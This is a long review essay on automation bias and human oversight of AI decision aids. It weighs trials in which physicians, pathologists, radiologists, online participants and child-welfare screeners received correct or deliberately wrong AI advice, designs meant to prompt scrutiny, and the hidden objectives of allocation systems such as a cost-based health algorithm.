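Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan for *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. Between June and August 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as conventional reference sources. Half the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

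Three assessors, who did not know which group a physician belonged to, scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected only the three vignettes that contained them, they lowered the score on each by about 28 points. Reading the recommendations was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to read them.

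The lower scores may show the effect of wrong information rather than automation bias. A physician who received a false laboratory result, or bad advice from a senior colleague, would also do worse. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the physicians checked the advice, which scores alone don't show. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, nonetheless treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias.

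The comparison group adds to the problem because it received sound advice on all six vignettes. A physician in the other group who spotted and dismissed every planted error would still have worked on three vignettes without help, so she might have scored lower without being misled. Some of the 14 points may therefore reflect missing help. A group with no advice would have shown how much, and a group that got the same errors from a named human colleague would have shown whether it mattered that a machine gave them.

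The trial therefore doesn't establish the mechanism, but a misdiagnosed patient is no better off if the cause was misinformation. It does show that wrong advice can still mislead physicians after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training reduced the harm, because every participant had taken the course.

### Explanations that exposed the fault

An expert should benefit most from explanations that reveal a model is using bad reasons. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, before language models were common in medicine. They asked hospital clinicians in 13 US states to judge whether patients had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. MDedge reported that 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with image-based explanations and 231 saw the predictions alone.

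The clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a normal model and its explanations than unaided. With systematically biased models, their accuracy fell by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce the harm, even though they revealed the bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

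These explanations were faithful, but a clinician who saw the highlighting still had to work out that bone density was a proxy for age, that age was driving the prediction, and that she should therefore discount it. A written explanation could have stated all this, so the result does not directly apply to language models. But it is evidence against the idea that faithful explanations are enough for a busy expert to catch a faulty system.

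### Doctors, students and the public

A study led from Columbia University, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, compared people with and without medical training. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version, gives the details. Each of 623 members of the public looked at 12 photographs and judged whether the mark on the skin was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12. Participants saw its prediction either alone or with one of three explanations: a heat map of the image, similar photographs, or a written explanation from a language model. The table gives the change in their accuracy.

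| What the public saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written explanations raised accuracy the most when the AI was right and lowered it the most when the AI was wrong. Overall they raised accuracy by 7.7 points, more than any of the others, but only because the AI was usually right. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right only about 61% of the time, the 13.4-point gain when it was right and the 21.1-point loss when it was wrong would roughly cancel out (0.61 × 13.4 ≈ 0.39 × 21.1).

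Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task: naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. With the AI's help, correct first diagnoses rose by 21.5 percentage points, from 11.5%. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, Xu says experts can judge an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence.

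This is a plausible account of expertise, but the physicians had very little accuracy to lose by following wrong advice. Each saw about 2.5 wrong predictions. If a physician's unaided accuracy on those cases matched her average, she would have answered about 0.3 of them correctly before seeing the advice. Copying every wrong suggestion would therefore have given her almost the same score as ignoring them all. Relative self-reliance, as the term was used for the loan experiments, would be based on hardly any cases here.

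Xu and colleagues tried to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task by giving the same photographs to 320 medical students. The students were more deferential than the physicians, but the measure of deference is flawed. It counts people as deferential if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. This could include a student who rejected a wrong suggestion and then gave a wrong diagnosis of their own. On a task this hard, people who know less would be counted as deferential more often even if they were no more inclined to follow the AI.

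The researchers also randomly assigned participants either to record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion or to see the suggestion first. Among physicians given written explanations, seeing the suggestion first raised the share who were deferential by 19 percentage points, the largest increase for any kind of help. Random assignment makes differences in knowledge a less likely cause. But each of the eight groups had only about 19 physicians, so 19 points amounts to about four people, and the order made no significant difference to the physicians' final accuracy (p = .572). Those who saw the suggestion first also got a second look at each photograph with the advice hidden, which a working clinic would rarely offer.

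One clear benefit of written explanations was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it did without AI (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08). A doctor who knows when she is unsure can ask for a second opinion. The explanations did not improve the physicians' diagnoses. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's article in *MIT News*, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but the 8-point gap between the prediction alone and the written explanation was not statistically significant (p = .268).

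If expertise protects doctors by giving them something to compare the advice with, it should not protect them when they know nothing relevant. Digital Health Insights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues that fit this prediction. An AI labelled patients with a fictitious disease as highly or only slightly sensitive to a treatment. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, yet doctors judged it more effective in the patients labelled highly sensitive. In the second experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and the doctors made the same mistake. Laypeople had responded similarly in an earlier study by the same team. Medical training did not prevent the mistake, although it could have taught the doctors to compare recovery rates.

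### Halfway to the machine's figure

It is easy to count how often people follow advice on a diagnosis, but many professional judgements are estimates, which people can move part of the way towards the advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, which pathologists do before genetic tests because a sample with too few tumour cells can produce a false negative. Each expert judged 20 images alone, then judged them again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate, a display of the cells it had detected and example images to explain its reasoning.

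The advice improved the estimates on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds per image. One method of DNA sequencing requires a threshold of 25% tumour cells. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, the expert switched sides of this threshold to agree with the AI. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in the other 38. The study counts these 38 cases, 7% of all aided estimates, as automation bias.

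The experts gave their own first estimate and the AI's figure nearly equal weight, 0.55 and 0.44. That is often a sensible way to combine two opinions, and it explains how the average error could fall while right answers were lost at the threshold. For example, an expert might correctly put a sample at 20%, then see the AI's figure of 40% and settle on 30%. She has not adopted the AI's answer and may feel she has kept her independence, but she has cleared the sample for a test it may be unable to support.

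The 7% figure could understate or overstate the influence of wrong advice. Its denominator includes the many cases in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start, so when the expert was initially right and the AI was wrong, experts must have given up their answers more than 7% of the time. But no one judged the images twice without the AI, and because visual estimates vary, some experts would have crossed the threshold on a second viewing anyway.

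There were 19 of these reversals both with and without the ten-second limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth under the limit (an average error of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4). The limit also increased the weight experts gave the AI's figure from 0.41 to 0.48, on a scale from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it. Experts with more than 15 years in the field still relied on the AI, but they gave its figure about 0.18 less weight than those with fewer than five years, after accounting for confidence.

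### A case where fuller reasons helped

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from radiology. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 patients from a short description and scans. One group worked without a language model. The other groups received a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step account that led to a single diagnosis.

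Radiologists who read the step-by-step accounts scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those without the model, and 7.2 points higher than those who got the plain diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the accounts helped the radiologists see when the model was wrong. The table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. For the ranked list, it counts only the first diagnosis. Where there are two figures, the first is for cases in which the model's explanation was correct and the second for cases in which it was wrong.

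| Form of advice | Model's own accuracy | Radiologists agreed when it was right | Radiologists agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 90.1% / 81.2% | 25.0% / 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first choice) | 87.7% / 75.0% | 63.3% / 80.0% |
| Step-by-step account | 80% | 90.8% / 94.0% | 30.4% (explanation always wrong) |

The step-by-step account does seem to have made wrong advice easier to reject than the ranked list did, but radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with it as with the plain diagnosis. It had an advantage over the plain diagnosis because radiologists followed right advice more often, and because the model was right more often when the researchers asked it to reason in steps. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model's diagnosis and explanation were equally good or bad in all three formats, the step-by-step account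 no longer had a significant effect.

This is a better outcome than in the loan experiments, because the extra reasons did not make the radiologists noticeably worse at resisting errors. It may reflect the radiologists' expertise, since they averaged 13.6 years of medical experience and could compare each step with the scan. The list's poor results are harder to reconcile with the idea that alternatives help a doubtful reader by giving them other options to consider. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so radiologists stop thinking of others. The model's first choice was also wrong in more cases in that format, and the cases were different.

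### In working clinics

Unlike these professionals, clinicians at Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, had a patient in the room. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that runs inside the clinic's electronic record and is based on an OpenAI language model. It reads what the clinician enters at several points in a visit and intervenes only when it detects a possible error. iAfrica describes the tool's signals as green for no problem, yellow for a warning and red for a serious safety concern.

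*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult at 15 clinics. Independent physicians rated the care. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering investigations, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. These reductions are relative, so clinicians with the tool would make about 21 diagnostic errors for every 25 made without it over the same number of visits.

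OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, names the company as the study's funder and notes that the study had not completed peer review. OpenAI employees also co-wrote the study. The company presents it as evidence that AI support brings benefits while keeping clinicians "fully in control".

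A later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics measured patient outcomes. It assigned 52 clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients but are not physicians, to a newer version of AI Consult, and 51 to the same record system with AI Consult switched off. The officers enrolled 9,691 patients. ReachMD reports that documentation and treatment planning improved, but that treatment failure, the main outcome, showed no measurable short-term difference.

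The two results are compatible. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, so fewer errors may change outcomes too little to detect. Some of the earlier reduction in errors may also reflect better records more than better care. AI Consult flags gaps in documentation as well as doubtful decisions, so a physician who rates a visit from its record may see fewer errors only because the clinician wrote more down.

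Neither comparison can show how clinicians respond to wrong advice, because total errors with and without a tool don't separate the errors it prevents from any it causes. AI Consult usually comments after the clinician has entered a judgement, as the adapted ONCOCIN program did in the 1980s with physicians' treatment plans. This order keeps the advice from shaping the clinician's first judgement, but a green signal could still lead clinicians to overlook an error that the system missed.

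Clinicians can also fail to use good advice. iAfrica reports that two patients died during the 2025 study and that both deaths were judged potentially preventable if clinicians had followed the alerts. If the clinicians saw those alerts and disregarded them, they relied on the system too little. A clinic that taught its staff only to distrust the tool could have more cases like these.

### Screeners who knew something the score did not

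Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offer a longer record of professionals overruling a machine. They take calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and help decide whether the county should investigate. For each report, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates a risk score from the county's records. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysed four years of decisions and interviewed the screeners.

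If the county had followed the score alone, it would have investigated reports about Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than reports about white children. With the screeners making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. The screeners still used the score, but in interviews they described weighing the whole situation and adjusting for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

They could do so because they had information that the score left out. A screener knew what the caller had alleged, while the score drew on administrative records of the family's past. A family with a long record could therefore get a high score after a minor complaint, and a family unknown to the county could get a low one after a serious allegation. The screener could notice this mismatch without any explanation of how the tool worked. A pathologist is in a weaker position because she and the AI work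 from the same image. If her reading differs from the AI's, she has no second source to show which is wrong.

A smaller racial gap does not prove that the screeners' individual decisions were right. Nobody can observe what would have happened to a child if the county had made the opposite choice, and the score predicted something narrower than the harm screeners were trying to prevent. But the case shows that professionals with real responsibility do not always defer to a system's advice. It also suggests that any hospital or bank that relies on human oversight should ask what information the overseer has about a case that the system lacks.

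### Professionals who could ask questions

All of this advice was one-off. Qazi and colleagues offered prepared recommendations, the screeners were given a number, and the dermatology, radiology and pathology aids each showed a fixed prediction or explanation. AI Consult comes closest to an exchange because it responds several times during a visit, but it issues alerts and does not answer a clinician's questions about them.

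Very few studies of real dialogue have used professionals. The 45 health workers who tried TalkToModel used it to look up facts about a diabetes model, and the 134 managers and other decision-makers in the factory study used a chatbot to retrieve data. Neither group had to accept or reject a recommendation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a randomised trial with 60 trained physicians in Pakistan, which tested whether training improves diagnostic reasoning when physicians have access to a language model. None of the three studies was designed to measure how often a professional gives up a right answer after questioning an aid that is wrong. The Delft loan experiment measured how often people did this, but with online participants.

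Trials of ways to reduce automation bias among physicians have begun, but they too have mostly used one-off advice. Conversation would bring back the problem of order that Xu and colleagues identified, because a physician who opens a chat by asking what disease the patient has sees the machine's answer before committing to her own.

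## Can the interface be designed to provoke scrutiny?

The simplest remedy for the problem of order is to have the physician record a diagnosis before the system shows its own. This is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think for themselves when making a decision. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs make doctors pause to reconsider their first impression. Designers of decision aids have also tried withholding the recommendation, asking questions and bringing in a second opinion.

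Any of these could reduce overreliance merely by making people reject more advice, so a fair test also has to count the correct recommendations they reject, but few studies report both overreliance and these mistaken rejections.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They suspected that people seldom examine each explanation and instead form a general view of whether the AI is competent. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested a swap. In a quarter of the meals, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

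Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or make their own choice first and then revise it. When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people who saw its suggestion at once followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. People who faced one of the three obstacles followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time. The three obstacles did not differ significantly from one another.

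Over all the meals, accuracy on this choice was almost the same with an obstacle (57%) as without one (56%). People who faced an obstacle did better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse when it was right. A rough estimate from these averages is that they rejected 33% of the right suggestions, compared with 28% for the others. This suggests that part of the improvement came from rejecting more advice overall, whether it was right or wrong.

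People also liked the interfaces with obstacles less and rated them as more complex. The more people liked and trusted an interface, the worse they tended to do when the AI was wrong. A bank that chose its software by surveying its staff might therefore choose the version with which they catch fewer errors. The obstacles can also take time. The 30-second wait would add 25 minutes to a queue of 50 loan files.

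The obstacles helped less with the whole swap, which included choosing the replacement. People followed the AI's wrong suggestion in full 30% of the time without an obstacle and 26% with one, not a significant difference. The best replacement depended partly on how many flavour molecules two foods share, which few people know, whereas anyone can notice that the AI's list leaves out something on the plate. Without the AI, participants got the whole swap right only 18% of the time, so extra thought was less likely to correct the AI's mistakes.

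### Judging first while the aid fails

Medical training should help people judge an AI's advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers call them all physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. They told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its recommendations were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the visual display of the sound also came from a different recording.

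Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The other half listened and gave a judgement, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers expected the second group to catch more errors.

Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, and judging before seeing the AI's recommendation did not improve it overall. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so answering correctly meant rejecting the AI. People who saw the recommendation first did this 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who judged first. The effect of order varied significantly between blocks (p = .037), but each group had only 24 people. The result gives little support to the claim that judging first helps, and only weak evidence that it does harm.

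Among people who judged first, the accuracy of initial judgements held steady, but as the AI deteriorated, their final answers became less accurate than their initial ones because they switched from right answers to wrong ones. Their confidence in their initial judgements fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led them to doubt themselves instead of the system. Only three people in each group mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, although when asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% of all participants said they had noticed.

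The same participants also rejected good advice. In the first block, they were less accurate than the AI, which was right 90% of the time. They must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of them caught its one error.

### Why a disagreement may not help

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes reasoning about a case from judging whether an AI's output is accurate, well supported and applicable to the patient. Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output makes a doctor reason about the case, but it gives her no guidance on what to do when the AI disagrees.

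Suppose again that the loan officer judges 80% of applications correctly, that her aid judges 95% correctly, and that their errors are unrelated. In 100 applications they will disagree on about 23, and the aid will be right on about 19 of those. If she knows nothing else, she does better to follow the aid whenever they disagree, but she then also abandons her own answer in the four cases where she was right. Making her judge first takes time and changes none of her decisions. To do better, she needs something that distinguishes those four cases, such as an error in the file or a fact about the applicant that the aid did not have.

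Now suppose that a software update leaves the aid right only half the time. The officer and the aid will disagree about 50 applications in 100, and she will be right in 40 of those. Siding with the aid is now a bad policy. Each disagreement looks the same as before, but there are more than twice as many.

Few participants in the heart-sound trial spotted such a change, but a hospital that stored each doctor's first judgement could count the disagreements automatically. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect a malfunction than doctors under time pressure. Having doctors judge first could help hospitals and developers do this, even if it did little for the doctor in each case, because the advice would not have influenced the stored judgements.

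### Evidence instead of a recommendation

A more radical design replaces the usual recommendation and justification with evidence for and against each likely option, so that the overseer can explore the options and reason about them. Miller proposed this approach, called evaluative AI, in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). A loan officer, for example, could ask for the evidence for and against approval, then for and against refusal. Miller accepted that recommendations may still be best for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale.

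*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) reports a test in which 302 online participants judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. The predictive model was wrong about six of the 12 houses. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction. For the second and third groups, the researchers counted how often people's answers matched the model's.

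| What people saw | Matched a wrong prediction | Differed from a right prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction only | 54.2% | 41.3% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53.3% | 24.4% |

Hiding the prediction seems to have produced nearly all of the drop in overreliance, since the two groups that didn't see it matched wrong predictions about equally often. Showing evidence on every price let people keep much of the benefit of good advice that they otherwise lost, and it took no extra time. Their judgements were also slightly better overall, on a measure that rewards people for being confident only when they are right.

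In a second experiment, 95 people explained their answers in writing. Those with evidence on every price used it more than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had almost equal support. But the evidence came from the same model as the prediction and could be wrong in the same way. One house had a high price, but the evidence favoured medium and counted strongly against high. All the participants who saw this evidence chose medium.

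Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the idea on a different task and found no significant improvement. Participants read 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the chance that the person earned more than the median income. Those in the evaluative group could click one button for evidence in favour and another for evidence against. Other groups automatically saw the evidence, a recommendation, both or neither. Participants could earn a bonus of up to £6 for accurate estimates. Kornowicz kept the number of cases small because Miller had intended the approach for infrequent, high-stakes decisions.

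People in Kornowicz's study engaged only superficially with the evidence, and their reasoning resembled that of people using ordinary recommendations. The two experiments differed in many ways, so it is hard to say why their results differed. People in the house-price study saw evidence without asking for it, which may be one reason. Kornowicz also found in a pretest that people did not understand the house-price study's style of bar chart well, and so added written descriptions. If participants in the earlier study had the same difficulty, overreliance may have dropped partly because they ignored the model instead of weighing its evidence.

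*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more mental effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation. The house-price study did not find that it took longer, but the participants had no other work waiting. An officer with a queue of files might look up the evidence for the option she already favours and stop there.

### Questions and disagreements

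A conversational system can also phrase its reasons as questions. It could ask a loan officer whether a payment missed six years ago is good evidence that the applicant won't repay this loan, instead of stating that a poor credit history makes repayment unlikely. The officer then has to explain how the fact supports the conclusion, and may find that she can't.

Quan and Chin (2026), in *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty*, describe earlier systems that asked probing questions but did little of the analysis. Their assistant, SERA, summarises a person's notes and then asks what matters most or what information is missing. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time before choosing between them. They chose more accurately and felt more confident with SERA, especially when it was hard to predict whether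 further searching would pay off. But SERA never recommended an option, so the experiments didn't test whether people would catch wrong advice. Questions can also steer people, because the system decides which step to question. For example, "Isn't a missed payment a bad sign?" would lead the officer back to refusal.

Another conversational design shows where the person and the system disagree and invites the person to discuss the disagreement. The steered chat in the Delft loan study did something similar, without significant benefit. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a fuller version with 70 US physicians, who worked through up to six written cases in an hour. The physician and a customised GPT-4 each assessed the case. The system could then produce a table that listed the proposed diagnoses, showed who had suggested each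 one and criticised them all, and the physician could then question the system freely.

In one trial, 27 physicians saw the AI's assessment before answering, and 43 answered first and then saw it. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's assessment. Those who saw the AI's assessment first scored 85%, and the AI alone averaged 87%. The difference between the two orders was not significant overall, but the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, the group that saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher (p = .026).

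This does not show that doctors should let the AI go first, because the AI outperformed unaided physicians on these cases and its greater influence alone could explain the higher scores. The trial also cannot show which order would make physicians better at catching AI errors, since the researchers planted none. The orders also differed in how physicians got the table of disagreements, which appeared automatically if the AI went second and was optional if it went first. In the group that judged first, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

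Going second also affected the AI. Physicians in that group pasted their initial answers into the system along with the case, and the AI did not always follow its instructions to disregard them. In a comparison of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it went second, but only 3% when it went first. A physician might mistake this overlap for independent confirmation. A designer could avoid the problem by having the AI complete its assessment before it receives the physician's, then showing the two together.

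At least 95% of each group said they would use the tool in their daily work, although physicians who volunteer for such a trial probably like AI more than most. The average case took 631 seconds when the AI went first and 688 seconds when the physician did, which was not a significant difference. A third of the physicians who went first never used the open discussion, compared with 11% of those who went second.

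One exchange in the open discussion did expose an error. The AI had claimed that a patient had a fever, and a physician replied that there was no fever in the case description. The recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F, and the AI conceded the point. The physician could catch this mistake because the temperature was in the file.

### What the extra scrutiny costs

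Three of the experiments show how often people followed wrong advice with and without a remedy. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for people without the remedy and the second is for people with it.

| Remedy and task | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle before the advice (ingredient to remove) | 64% → 48% | about 28% → 33% |
| Judging first (last ten heart sounds) | 35% → 48% | No advice was right |
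| Evidence on every option, no recommendation (house prices) | 74% → 53% | 18% → 24% |

Whether a remedy reduces mistakes overall depends on how often the aid is wrong. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, it does so when

share of advice that is wrong × fall in wrong advice followed > share of advice that is right × rise in right advice rejected

In the house-price study, acceptance of wrong recommendations fell by 20.6 percentage points and rejection of correct ones rose by 6.6. Removing the recommendation would therefore improve decisions only if the aid were wrong more than about 24% of the time. The rougher meal figures give nearly the same threshold. Even this threshold may be too low, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may still choose another wrong one.

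Suppose instead that an aid is wrong in only five cases out of 100. If the house-price effects carried over unchanged, the remedy would stop people from following about one wrong recommendation and cause them to reject about six right ones. A hospital might accept this if following a wrong recommendation could leave a cancer untreated and rejecting a right one meant only an extra scan. It looks like a poor trade for routine loans. The effects might not carry over, though, because the aids in these experiments were wrong in a quarter or half of the cases, and people may respond differently to one that rarely fails.

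### Warnings on doubtful cases

An interface that prompts extra scrutiny only when the advice is doubtful could avoid much of this burden. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial of such a design with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Its format was close to that of Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial, but the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1 and both groups had planted errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrialsFinder, participants had to be registered to practise in Pakistan and have at least ten hours of training in using a language model.

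The design combined a general reminder, which gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, with a warning specific to each case, which showed a traffic light and an accuracy rating for the recommendation. The rating shown was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who received both the reminder and the warning scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

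The researchers call this a behavioural nudge, but it gave physicians new information as well as prompting them to think. A red light showed them which recommendation to doubt, which a forced pause would not have done. The trial tested the two parts together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. The heart-sound trial gives some reason to doubt the general reminder, because its participants also received an accuracy figure, which may have made them trust the AI too much.

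The result is a single score for the quality of the diagnostic reasoning, which does not separate the planted errors that physicians caught from the good recommendations that they rejected because of an undeserved warning. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the other models to detect, because they came from the researchers and three models assessing the case afresh had no particular reason to repeat them. If language models tend to share a misconception about a disease, all three could approve a wrong recommendation and the physician would see a green light, with the same risk of false reassurance as in the Nairobi clinics.

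### Teaching people to recognise errors

Warnings direct the overseer's attention, but she still needs to know enough to judge the case. A decision aid might be able to teach her. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested a system that predicted which answer a person would probably choose and explained how the AI's choice differed from it. In an experiment with 628 people, compared with explanations that only justified the AI's choice, these explanations improved people's ability to make such decisions on their own without reducing the accuracy of decisions made with the AI.

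In such an explanation, a loan officer might read that she probably favours approval because of the applicant's high income, and then see why income predicts repayment poorly among people with several recent defaults. She could use that knowledge on later files, including ones where the aid is wrong. But if the aid has learned a false pattern, she could learn it too, and her independent judgement would then agree with the aid in the cases where she needed to overrule it.

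## How can a recommendation be explained while its objective stays hidden?

The objective of an allocation system is the quantity its builders designed it to maximize or minimize. People can disagree about what that objective should be. A donated liver, for example, could go to the patient who would die soonest without it or to the one who would gain the most years of life from it. A decision aid can correctly answer every question about a case without mentioning the objective.

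For example, an employment agency might have one free place on a training course. Its model estimates that the course would raise Ana's chance of finding work within a year from 50% to 80%, and Ben's from 10% to 30%. The agency has also decided to add 15 points for anyone out of work for more than two years, which applies to Ben. Ana scores 30 and Ben scores 35, so the system recommends Ben.

A caseworker asks why Ben scored higher than Ana, and the system correctly replies that his long unemployment added 15 points. She could easily read this as a prediction that the course works better for people like Ben. But the model predicts that he would gain less than Ana, and the 15 points reflect a policy. The agency wants people in work within a year, but it will accept somewhat fewer such results to reach people who have been unemployed for a long time. To learn about this policy, the caseworker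 has to ask what the score is for.

### What an allocation maximises

Most systems of this kind solve some version of the same problem:

maximise x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₙvₙ, while x₁c₁ + x₂c₂ + … + xₙcₙ ≤ B

There are n candidates. For candidate i, xᵢ is 1 if that person is served and 0 if not, vᵢ is the value of serving them, and cᵢ is how much of the budget serving them uses. The budget, B, could be the number of course places or nurses. If everyone uses the same amount, the solution is to rank people by vᵢ and serve them from the top until the budget runs out.

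The value v usually has parts of its own:

vᵢ = w₁b₁ᵢ(T) + w₂b₂ᵢ(T) + …

Here b₁ᵢ(T) is how much serving person i advances the first aim over a period T, and w₁ is the weight the designers gave that aim. For the agency, the first aim is employment, the second is reaching the long-term unemployed, and T is one year.

An explanation of Ben's score may leave out any of these choices. If the agency had ranked people by their chance of finding work after the course, Ana would have beaten Ben by 80 to 30, although she had an even chance of a job without the course. With a bonus of 5 points instead of 15, she would have won by 30 to 25. If the benefit of Ben's training came in its second year, the score would not count it. The budget also matters, because two places would be enough for both of them. With only one place, a new applicant who scored 40 would displace Ben without any change to his file,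 and a counterfactual search that alters only Ben's own details can't find that reason.

Designers also have to measure the aims. Often they can't do so directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about. For example, "in work within a year" is a proxy for a better working life. Every allocation system needs proxies, and some fail in ways that can't be seen in any single case.

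### Cost in place of need

The best-documented failure comes from American health care. Many hospitals run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing attention and appointments. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that a widely used commercial algorithm had given 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

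The algorithm's stated purpose was to predict complex health needs, but its makers trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. They had reason to expect this to work, since sicker patients generally cost more and the industry commonly used the same target.

But at the same score, Black patients were sicker. Around the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to care, including transport, distrust, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Patients who get less care have smaller bills, so the algorithm gave them lower scores.

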